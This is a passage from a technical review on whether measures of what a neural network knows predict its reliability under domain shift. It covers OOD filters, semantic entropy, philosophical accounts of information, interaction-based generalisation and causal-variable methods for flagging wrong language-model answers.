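The proposed remedy is a filter that uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images. The filter measures the distance in DINOv2's representation between each new image and its 50th-closest training image, and rejects the new image if that distance is above a threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. A second detector, based on the network trained for the task, then checks the accepted images for unfamiliar classes. The table shows false-positive rates for the colon network.

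| Method | New classes of colon tissue | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Distance to nearby training images | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| The same distance, after the filter | 41.5% | 0.2% |
| Distance in DINOv2's representation only | 67.4% | 0.0% |

The filter nearly eliminates false positives for other datasets but doesn't help with new types of tissue. It also works poorly if the training set contains outliers. One training set of rock photographs included a picture of a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold so far that the false-positive rate for other datasets was 52.5%. Setting the threshold to accept only 98% of the training images cut that rate to 27.9%.

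The evidence supports the remedy more strongly than the explanation. Confidence and distance to nearby training images come from the same colon network, but for other datasets confidence has a false-positive rate of 53.0%, while distance has a rate of 13.2%. The network must therefore have kept much information about the domain that its confidence doesn't reflect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the mutual information between the representation and the domain, and that a detector can do badly even when this information is present. Ordinarily trained networks may also be far from the ideal bottleneck in the theorem.

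The theorem also shows why the features needed for correct answers can differ from those needed to detect a new domain. In the two-feature model, a network that keeps only the bird feature stays correct however the backgrounds change, but it can't detect that they have changed. A filter for unfamiliar images probably wouldn't help a network that relies on the background, because it would likely miss a landbird on water, which is still a photograph of a bird in a natural setting.

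### Semantic entropy in language models

Training several copies of a large language model often takes too much computing power. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) have the copies share most of their weights. They split each weight matrix into directions and their strengths, then keep the directions fixed and train separate strengths for each copy. This increases the number of parameters by less than 1%. They report that it makes the models' predicted probabilities more accurate on image and language tasks. But since all the copies start from the same pretrained model, they might also share its spurious features, in which case they wouldn't disagree about them.

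Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, needs only one language model. The usual entropy of a model's output is misleading because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy of these strings is 1.57 bits, although they all give the same answer.

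To calculate semantic entropy, one samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, usually by having a language model check whether each answer implies the other. If p(c) is the probability of meaning c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c).

For the ten answers about Paris, it is 0. If five of them had named Lyon instead, it would be 1 bit.

Semantic entropy measures the total uncertainty in one model's answers, so it can be high because the question is ambiguous. It can also be 0 when the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method further in 2024, use it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one sample to the next. They do not intend it to detect errors that a model makes consistently because of what it learned in training.

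Domain shift can produce this kind of consistent error. Suppose a user asks a model who the president is, a familiar question whose answer has changed because of an election held after the model's training data ends. If the model names the previous president in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong.

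## What else could be meant by what a network knows?

A language model that keeps naming the previous president has plenty of information about presidents in its weights, but it doesn't know who the president is. The measures so far all quantify some kind of information. Philosophers and some AI researchers have asked what knowledge requires beyond information. If a good definition of knowledge excluded spurious features, it might also suggest a way to detect them.

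### Dretske's definition of information

Mutual information is an average over many cases, so it doesn't identify what information a particular signal carries. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to define this in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). For him, a signal carries the information that p only if p is certain given the signal and the conditions of the channel, but would be uncertain without the signal. He then defined knowledge as belief caused by such information.

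Channel conditions are things a signal depends on but that we treat as fixed. For a car's fuel gauge, they include the wiring and the float in the tank. While these work, a needle at the halfway mark carries the information that the tank is half full. If the wiring fails, the needle may stay at the halfway mark, but it no longer carries that information.

Dretske required certainty rather than, say, a probability of 95%, so that information would survive when people combine messages or pass them on. If 95% were enough, two independent messages could each carry the information that something is true without together carrying the information that both things are true, because the probability of both would be only about 90%. With 14 such messages, the probability that all of them are true would be below 50%.

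In the two-feature model, when the background S disagrees with the label 5% of the time, S has 0.71 bits of mutual information with the label but never carries the information that the bird is a waterbird, whereas the bird feature C does. Dretske's definition therefore separates the two features, but only because C always matches the label in this model. If C matched the label only 90% of the time, neither feature would meet the definition, and nor would almost anything else that real networks learn.

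If S and C always match in training, S may qualify too. Dretske required the link to be lawful rather than coincidental, so this depends on whether the researchers' procedure for pasting birds onto backgrounds counts as a channel condition. We can't tell from the training images. If the procedure does count, a domain shift is a change in the channel conditions, like the broken wire in the fuel gauge. After a complete reversal, water in the background guarantees a landbird. The network's representation then carries the information that the bird is a landbird, even though the network still outputs "waterbird".

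### The problem of misrepresentation

Under this definition, nothing can carry the information that p when p is false. So if a state of a network means "waterbird" only because it carries that information, it can never be wrong. In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure the conditions are right. The state keeps that meaning afterwards, even when something else triggers it, so it can misrepresent.

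Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that Dretske's learning period doesn't settle what a state means. Suppose a learner sees waterbirds only on water and forms a state that water alone can trigger. If a landbird on water had appeared during the learning period, it would have triggered the state too. The state could equally mean "waterbird, or landbird on water", in which case it isn't wrong when a landbird on water triggers it later. The learning period corresponds to the training domain, and Fodor's objection resembles the earlier result that training data without mismatches can't show which feature is stable.

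Dretske later argued that a state misrepresents if its function is to indicate something and it fails to do so. The designers of an image classifier decide its function. This makes "waterbird" the wrong answer for a landbird, but it doesn't help estimate how often the network will give that answer.

Dretske's account therefore defines reliability relative to a set of channel conditions but doesn't predict it. He held that a receiver can gain knowledge from a signal without first checking that those conditions hold. That is a reasonable reply to a sceptic, but an engineer who wants to use a network at a new hospital needs to check whether they hold there.

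### Flint's objection to mutual information

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, starts from physics and asks what it would mean for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. In his main example, a computer in a shipping container uses a camera to search for an object, then records its location. Mutual information is a property of probability distributions, so calculating it would take many runs with the object in different places, rather than a single run. If the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, the computer's memory ends up with 3 bits of information about the location, however it encodes them.

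But light from the object also falls on everything else in view, including the computer's case. Each photon may slightly change the surface it hits, so the microscopic state of the case also has high mutual information with the object's location. It would be odd to conclude that the case knows where the object is.

Mutual information also fails to capture gains in self-knowledge. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram seems to gain knowledge about itself. But the computer's mutual information with itself always equals its entropy, so the measure can't reflect this gain. By the same measure, a rock is already "a perfect map of itself". Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information must also be useful and accessible to something that pursues goals.

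Readers suggested several repairs in the comments. One proposed starting from the most basic definition, that knowledge is just mutual information, and building richer kinds of knowledge on it. For example, information would be accessible relative to a goal if it made a system better at reaching that goal. But this requires defining a goal, a difficulty raised in the same discussion.

Another reader pointed out that the information in the case depends on very subtle differences. It would probably disappear if we measured both objects less precisely, while the record in the computer's memory would survive. We could therefore require information to be robust to small perturbations before counting it as knowledge.

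A further comment questioned whether the case has the information at all, and compared it to text encrypted with a one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. For someone who doesn't know the key, the encrypted text has no mutual information with the message. Similarly, someone unsure what other light had hit the case would learn little about the object from the marks.

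These conditions may exclude the computer's case, but not a spurious feature. In the training domain, the background is useful because it predicts the label 95% of the time. It is also accessible, in the precise sense given by usable information, and a little noise in the activations won't necessarily destroy it.

The one-time pad is more relevant to domain shift. Suppose we will use a network in one of two equally likely domains, and the background disagrees with the label 5% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Averaged over the two, the background agrees with the label half the time, so their mutual information is 0. For someone who knows the domain, which acts as the key, it is 0.71 bits. Mutual information can therefore reflect unreliability if its probabilities take possible shifts into account, but someone has to supply those probabilities because the training data doesn't contain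 them.

Flint's conditions explain why a network can carry information about the bird without using it. They don't define or predict reliability under domain shift, and he didn't propose them for that purpose.

### Information that a system needs

In *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert define usefulness without referring to a system's goals. They count only the correlations with the environment that the system needs to continue to exist. They measure how well the system continues to exist by how low the entropy of its state remains, because an organism is alive in only a small fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter.

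We can measure the value of a system's information by comparing its actual future with a counterfactual one, in which the system and its environment each start with the same distribution of states but the correlation between them is scrambled. If the system does worse in the counterfactual, its information was valuable. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information between system and environment that would let the system do as well as it actually does.

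This deals with Flint's examples. Scrambling the relation between the marks on the computer's case and the object's location would not change how long the case lasts. A rock doesn't need information about its surroundings to remain a rock. But an animal that remembers where its food is may starve if we scramble the relation between its memory and the food's location.

An image classifier doesn't have to classify correctly to keep existing, but we can adapt the idea by using accuracy in place of survival. For example, we could take a network that uses only the background and shuffle the backgrounds among the images.

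| Domain | Mutual information between background and label | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling | Value of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.71 bits | 95% | 50% | +45 points |
| New | 0.71 bits | 5% | 50% | −45 points |

Mutual information is the same in both domains, but the value changes sign. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition also allows negative values, for systems that would do better without some of their correlations. Under this adapted form of semantic information, content is reliable if its correlation with the label still helps the network in the new domain.

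This measure doesn't predict which content will stay reliable under domain shift. Calculating it in the new domain requires labels, because it depends on the network's accuracy there. In the training domain, shuffling shows only that the network relies on the background. Marty and colleagues also used shuffling to show reliance in their experiments with digits and watermarks.

### Knowledge as mechanisms

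Shuffling tests how a network behaves on inputs that don't occur naturally. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, make this kind of test the basis of their definition of knowledge. They assume that a set of underlying factors z, such as the shape of an object and its background, generates each input through a function g. A network f uses mechanism I, a subset of the factors, on a particular example if

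f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the factors in I.

A network uses a factor as its mechanism on an image if changing all the other factors makes no difference to the output. Suppose a network answers "waterbird" for an image of a landbird on water. If it gives the same answer whatever bird we paste onto the water, it uses the background as its mechanism on that image.

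The set of all factors always meets the definition, because keeping every factor the same leaves the input unchanged, so only the smallest sets are informative. An input can have more than one smallest set. For example, a network might answer "waterbird" if it detects either a waterbird or water. For a waterbird on water, the bird and the background are each enough to produce that answer, so each is a smallest mechanism. For a landbird on water, the only smallest mechanism is the background.

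A network's mechanism, meaning which factors it uses to answer, comes close to defining its reliability under a stated shift. If a network uses only the bird in every image, a shift that changes only the backgrounds can't change its answer for any bird. But invariance doesn't imply correctness, since a network that always answers "landbird" is invariant to everything. Reliability also requires that the factors the network uses keep the same relation to the label in the new domain.

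### What distillation passes on

Wu and colleagues use the definition to study distillation, in which a "student" network, usually a smaller one, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". They call the transfer of knowledge successful if both networks produce the same outputs when the underlying factors are systematically changed. Matching outputs on ordinary data isn't enough, since the student could be using a different feature to produce them.

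They compared three training methods:

- Standard distillation minimises the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities.
- Jacobian matching also makes the student's outputs respond to small changes in the input as the teacher's do.
- Contrastive distillation maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two networks' representations.

In one set of experiments, each image could contain up to three cues to its label: a photograph from CIFAR-10, a picture of a clothing item, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. Wu and colleagues made a dataset for each of the seven possible combinations of cues. They tried every pairing of teacher and student data and tested each student on all seven datasets.

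When both training sets contained the box, standard distillation produced students that relied on the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing. Students could also learn a cue that their teacher had never used. If the teacher used the box to label the images correctly, and the clothing also matched those labels, the student could learn to use the clothing. The two networks could therefore agree on the distillation data while relying on different features.

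Contrastive distillation made the students' outputs most similar to the teachers', measured by KL divergence. It also greatly reduced transfer of the box cue, especially when only one of the two training sets contained it. However, training was slower, and Wu and colleagues report an accuracy penalty of around 40%, which they think longer training might remove. Jacobian matching had a subtler effect and seemed most useful when the teacher's data had fewer spurious cues than the student's.

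This is some evidence that an information-theoretic training objective can affect which features a network uses. But the objective rewards similarity to the teacher rather than reliability, so its benefit depends on the teacher. Contrastive distillation could still transfer simple cues present in both datasets.

The other experiments used strings of bits. The teacher had learned a difficult parity rule, based on whether a selected group of bits contained an odd number of ones. The student's data also contained an easier parity rule that agreed with the label for some proportion of the examples. In the test data, the easier rule agreed with the label only by chance.

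Students eventually learned the difficult rule unless the easier one was right for every distillation example. Learning took longer when the easier rule worked for more of the examples, though Jacobian matching sped it up. A student can therefore learn the wrong mechanism from a teacher that has the right one and gives only correct answers, if the examples don't distinguish the two mechanisms.

Unlike most work on distillation, these experiments test networks under domain shift, but Wu and colleagues warn against treating their results as general, because the effects differ between datasets and kinds of input. Applying the definition also requires a list of the underlying factors and a way to change each one separately. That is possible with pasted birds but would be much harder with hospital scans, where the differences between scanners may be unknown. Someone who knows the factors can use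 mechanisms to predict whether a network will fail under a specified shift, but not which shift will occur. The definition also concerns only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't address whether causal variables inside a network help to predict reliability.

### Knowledge as interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines knowledge without needing a list of underlying factors. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) aim to split knowledge into separate, countable pieces so that they can identify which ones a layer adds or removes. They contrast this with the information bottleneck, which measures a total amount of information. Each piece is an interaction, an effect on the output that depends on a particular combination of input variables, such as words or image patches.

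Let v(x_T) be the network's score when only the variables in the set T are visible and the rest are masked. The score is usually the log odds of the correct label. An AND interaction between the variables in a set S is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T).

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S. Suppose a network classifies two-word texts as about food or not, and its input is "hot dog". The scores in this table are invented.

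| Visible words | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| "hot" | −0.5 | −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |
| "dog" | −2 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "hot dog" | 3 | 3 − (−0.5) − (−2) + (−1) = 4.5 |

The interaction of order 2 is 4.5, the part of the score that neither word accounts for by itself. Adding the four interactions gives −1 + 0.5 − 1 + 4.5 = 3, the score of the full text. For every way of masking the text, adding the interactions among the visible words gives the correct score.

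There are also OR interactions, which take effect if any of their variables is visible. In a film review, for instance, either "boring" or "disappointing" might be enough to lower the score.

The exact match is unsurprising, because there are as many AND interactions as ways of masking the input. The empirical claim is that most of these interactions are close to zero. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested image networks and language models on inputs divided into ten variables, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Across these networks and one for 3D shapes, the average number of interactions with a substantial effect ranged from 10 to 79. The 100 largest interactions alone reproduced the scores of masked inputs almost exactly (R² = 0.997).

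The same score can have more than one short list of interactions, because there are many ways to divide it into AND and OR parts. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, extracted the 100 largest interactions of each type twice from the same language model and sentence, using different starting values for the division. Only 21% of the interactions appeared both times. To address this, they search for interactions that several networks share. This makes the results more consistent, but the method itself then selects for agreement between networks.

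### Which interactions generalise?

The group's main claim about reliability is that low-order interactions generalise better than high-order ones. The group has tested this with several definitions of "generalise". *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) compares the distributions of interactions in training and test samples, using each interaction's average strength.

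The score, known as the Jaccard similarity, is the sum of the smaller of each pair of averages divided by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if two interactions average 0.8 and 0.4 in training and 0.6 and 0.1 in testing, the score is 0.7/1.2, or 0.58. Low-order interactions usually had more similar averages in training and testing.

This scores a whole group of interactions. To score them one at a time, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, train a second "baseline" network on the test samples. An interaction counts as generalisable if it also has a substantial effect of the same sign in the baseline network. Zhang, Ren and Lou used a baseline network similarly and found that over 70% of the strength of first-order interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75% at order 6. They argue that everything in the baseline network reflects patterns that generalise to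 the test data, but a network trained on a test set can overfit it.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that the strength of generalisable interactions falls steadily with order, while non-generalisable interactions are concentrated at medium orders. We would expect noise to produce this medium-order peak. Ten variables form 252 sets of five but only 10 sets of one, so if noise affects every set about equally, its total strength is about 25 times greater at order 5 than at order 1.

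The paper's experiments fit this pattern. When networks began to overfit, the interactions they added were mostly of medium order. Adding random noise to a network's weights, or small adversarial changes to its inputs, produced a similar peak. But the pattern describes groups of interactions, and the paper acknowledges that it can't determine whether any particular interaction will generalise.

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models during fine-tuning. They call an interaction generalisable if a different language model also has it, with the same sign. Early in fine-tuning, for example within the first 1,000 steps, the models mainly lost high-order interactions that other models didn't share and whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Later, the models gained similar interactions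 as the gap between training and test loss grew. They suggest using this change to decide when to stop training.

A network can have a small gap between training and test performance and still be inaccurate. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks biased towards interactions of different orders. The low-order networks had the smallest gaps but much higher training losses, while the high-order networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and had the largest gaps.

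### Do these results cover domain shift?

The evidence for the order rule comes from held-out data, comparisons between networks, and noise or adversarial changes. None of these experiments tests whether low-order interactions stay reliable when a spurious feature's relation to the label changes. The adversarial changes do alter the inputs, but Cheng, Zhang and colleagues used them to study the distribution of interactions, not to predict accuracy in a new domain.

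The rule may not carry over. Water in one patch of an image can produce a first-order interaction, while recognising a bird by its beak, feet and body may require a higher-order one. Preferring low orders would then favour the background. In text, the idiom "raining cats and dogs", an example from Chen and colleagues, needs an interaction between four words but means the same in most settings. The potentially offensive words in the hate-speech dataset can affect the score individually, but they are misleading when people quote or reclaim them.

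The baseline score has a similar limitation. A network might use only the background and give 95% probability to the label the background indicates. If the network's score is 0 when the background is masked, the background's first-order interaction is 2.94 when it indicates the correct label and −2.94 when it doesn't. A baseline network that learns the same rule from test samples in the training domain has the same interactions, so the background counts as generalisable. Comparing several networks trained on the same data wouldn't help if they all rely on the background.

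If we instead train the baseline network on a domain where the association is reversed, and it also uses only the background, its interactions have the opposite signs, so the score correctly classifies the background as non-generalisable. But training this baseline requires labelled examples from the new domain, so the score measures reliability there rather than predicting it.

Interactions therefore define generalisation within the training domain and give a rough way to predict it, but they do not yet define reliability under domain shift and have not been tested as a predictor of it. The order of an interaction might still be a useful predictor, since one can calculate it without data from the new domain. A direct test would be to train the original network on Waterbirds and the baseline network on images with evenly mixed backgrounds, then check whether low-order interactions are still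 the ones that transfer.

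## Do the internal variables that cause an answer predict its correctness better?

Wu and colleagues use a definition of mechanisms that compares only a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also change some of the network's internal activations and see whether the answer changes. This identifies activations that help to cause the answer, rather than ones that merely correlate with it. A score based on these activations might be better at detecting wrong answers in a new domain.

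### Swapping part of the activations

Suppose a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A simple algorithm would check whether the price is above the lower bound, check whether it is below the upper bound, and answer "yes" if both are true. To test whether the model works this way, a researcher runs it on two prompts, copies part of the activations from one run (the source) into the other (the base), and lets the base run continue.

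| Prompt | Bounds | Price | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3 to $8 | $5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source | $2 to $4 | $6 | Yes | No | No |

If the copied part encodes the result of the upper check, the answer to the base prompt should change to "no", even though the prompt's text hasn't changed. If it encodes the result of the lower check, the answer should stay "yes", because the price is above the lower bound in both prompts. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

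A variable is usually spread over many units, so the researcher also has to find out what to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a few directions in the space of activations that carry the variable. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, a swap replaces the base activations r_base with

r_base + QᵀQ(r_source − r_base).

For example, take two units and the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Base activations of (2, 1) have a component of 2 along it, and source activations of (−3, 1) have a component of −1. The swap replaces the base's component along that direction with the source's and keeps the base's component at right angles to it, which gives (0.2, −1.4). DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts Q to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's answers after swaps and the answers the algorithm predicts.

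### Two scores based on causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used these variables to flag wrong answers. They reasoned that a model that consistently does well on a task must have a systematic way of solving it, so an answer it produces another way is more likely to be wrong.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses several prompts from the training domain that the model answered correctly. It copies the variable from the run being scored into the runs on these prompts, and the score is the share of them that then give the expected answer. Suppose the model says that Oslo is in Norway. If copying its country variable into runs on ten prompts about other cities makes the model answer "Norway" nine times, the score is 0.9. Another version uses the probabilities of the expected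 words instead.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps once DAS has found the directions. A linear classifier predicts the variable's value from the activations along those directions, and the score is the probability of the most likely value. For a country variable, the score is 0.99 if the classifier assigns 99% probability to Norway, and about 0.5 if it splits the probability almost evenly between Norway and Sweden.

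Huang and colleagues compared these scores with the model's confidence and with correctness probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. One probe used activations at the last token of the prompt, a common choice made without regard to causal role. Another used activations at the place where DAS had located the variable.

They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks with two new domains each.

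| Task | Internal variable | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the bounds? | Results of the two checks | Another currency; typos |
| Which of two names isn't repeated? | Whether it came first or second | Chinese names; rephrased prompt |
| Which country is the city in? | The country | Prompt format in another language; examples all from one country |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the answer | Options with unusual labels; a false hint |
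| Refuse to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; rephrased prompt |

Half of the answers in each test set were correct. The next table gives AUROC in the training domain. For confidence, it uses whichever of four versions did best on each task.

| Task | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
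| Prices | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Countries | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |

The differences between methods were larger in the new domains, seven of which appear here.

| New domain | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
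|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Countries, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Countries, one-country examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, false hint | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
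| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten new domains, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. In one experiment, they made the shift gradually more severe by changing which country the country task's two examples came from. The model was 89% accurate with examples from Vietnam and 72% accurate with examples from Suriname. Between these two cases, AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.693 for one version of confidence, but only from 0.932 to 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

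The two correctness probes provide the clearest evidence that causal role matters, since they differ only in where they read the activations. On prices and countries, they performed equally well in the training domain, but the probe on the causal variable was better in all four new domains. Its average lead was 0.11 across these four and the two new domains for names. On the other two tasks, DAS located the variable at the last token, which the other probe also reads, so the probes performed almost identically.

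### What the method needs to know

Counterfactual simulation requires already knowing roughly how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier research, which specified the variables, their possible values and how they determined the answer. DAS also needs pairs of prompts with the answers that the algorithm predicts after a swap, and some versions of the score need rules for extracting the answer from free text. Unlike correctness probes, counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

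Counterfactual simulation can predict correctness with only partial knowledge of how a model reaches its answers. Nobody has a full account of how a language model answers questions about both abstract algebra and international law, so for the exam questions Huang and colleagues relied only on how the model handles the multiple-choice format. The method still beat confidence when the prompt contained a false hint, but did slightly worse in the training domain, scoring 0.785 against 0.810 for confidence.

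They also designed the new domains so that the correct algorithm stays the same and only irrelevant details change. This affects which errors the method can detect. Suppose both examples in a prompt are cities in Suriname, and the model then says that Oslo is in Suriname. If its country variable still holds Norway, copying the variable into other prompts will produce "Norway", which doesn't match the model's answer, so the score is low. The method detects this error because something other than the variable determined the answer.

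This method would fail for a network that always classifies Waterbirds images by background. For a landbird on water, the network's internal variable firmly indicates "waterbird", and copying it into other runs would produce "waterbird" every time. This wrong answer would get the same perfect score as every right one, so the AUROC would be 0.5. DAS wouldn't reveal the problem, because Huang and colleagues train it only on correctly answered examples, and this network answers correctly only when bird and background match. Swaps between those images can't show whether the variable represents the bird or the background.

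### Judging code in a new programming language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the same methods to a task without a known algorithm. They had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each program was correct. They assumed only that some internal variable determines this verdict, and used DAS to find six directions that carry it. They then checked the verdicts by running the programs against tests. The verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate, with correct and incorrect programs weighted equally.

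The table shows AUROC for predicting whether a verdict is right. The researchers trained each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in the same language or another.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, another | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
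| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. The stability of confidence is less impressive than it looks, because both columns average over the same test programs and the shift changes only the data used to train the trained predictors.

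The gain comes from the learned directions. Value probing, which makes no swaps at prediction time, did as well as counterfactual simulation. Using few directions doesn't explain the gain alone, because value probes on random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 under language shift.

High interchange accuracy did not guarantee that the directions would help predict correctness. In some later layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing there had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 under language shift, no better than with random directions. In two earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.68. Interchange accuracy measures only whether the directions control the verdict. If a model chose its verdict by tossing an internal coin, swapping the variable for the coin would produce the intended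 verdict every time, but that variable wouldn't help predict which verdicts were correct.

Huang and colleagues found something similar. In the training domain, directions with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness weakly in the new domains. Huang and colleagues suggest the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. Campos and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a swap can act through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and that several different sets of directions can have the same effect.

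The gain on code has other limits. It came mostly from identifying problems that Qwen3-Coder judges poorly. When comparing programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 under language shift. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and tested them on one of practical tasks, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5. The causal methods were also no better than the non-causal ones at predicting whether the program itself was correct. For gpt-oss, value probing was significantly worse at this than the best non-causal method, by 0.068.

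### Why ordinary correctness probes fail

An ordinary probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so finding the right answer in the activations is weak evidence that the model will give it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested language models on questions about cause and effect, some of them set in fictional worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe was at least 96.9% accurate on every model at recovering the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' own yes/no answers were about 50 percentage points less accurate.

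A probe trained to predict correctness directly avoids that problem, but it has to learn which activations go with right answers, and that relationship can change between domains. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to measure how much it changes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the test questions fixed and made the training data progressively less similar to them. The table gives results for one of the best probes, which reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 for chance, so it isn't comparable with AUROC.

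| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probability that the model gave to its own answer predicted correctness better than nearly every probe trained on other data. As in the code study, this probability couldn't become a worse predictor, because the test questions never changed. Huang and colleagues did change the prompts, and found that confidence often predicted correctness less well.

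The result for long answers depends partly on how one measures their quality. The table uses an automatic score for factual consistency with a reference answer. Stacey and colleagues also trained and tested probes using a language model's judgments of the answers. On one set of long medical answers, these probes scored 0.69 when trained on matching data, 0.31 when trained on many other datasets and 0.46 when trained on a different task. They lost accuracy under the shift but kept a substantial part of it.

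Small design choices mattered more than the probe's architecture. Middle layers transferred better than the last layer, and averaging the activations over the whole answer was better than using only its last token. These choices often made little difference in the training domain, so testing only there would have given little reason to prefer one option over another.

Stacey and colleagues also investigated why the probes failed. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on the same distribution, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between the activations and correctness seemed to change between distributions, especially for long answers, which is latent concept shift with the answer's correctness as the label.

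Measuring only the amount of information will miss this kind of failure, just as it misses a reversal of the correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds. The activations can carry as much information about correctness in the new domain as in the training domain, even when a probe trained on the original domain ranks wrong answers above right ones in the new one.

Stacey and colleagues propose relying less on the probe as the activations become less like those in its training data. Their method gives the probe at most half the weight and the answer's probability the rest. For short answers from Llama, this scored 0.66 with matching training data, 0.61 with many other datasets and 0.57 in the remaining cases, so it kept the probe's benefit where there was one. It didn't work well for long answers, where the answer's probability was no better than chance.

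### Comparing the model's answer with a probe's

A probe can also read what the answer should be, rather than whether the model's answer is right. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, did this with a simple memory task. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a query for one noun's action word. The pairs were new each time, so the model couldn't have memorised them in training.

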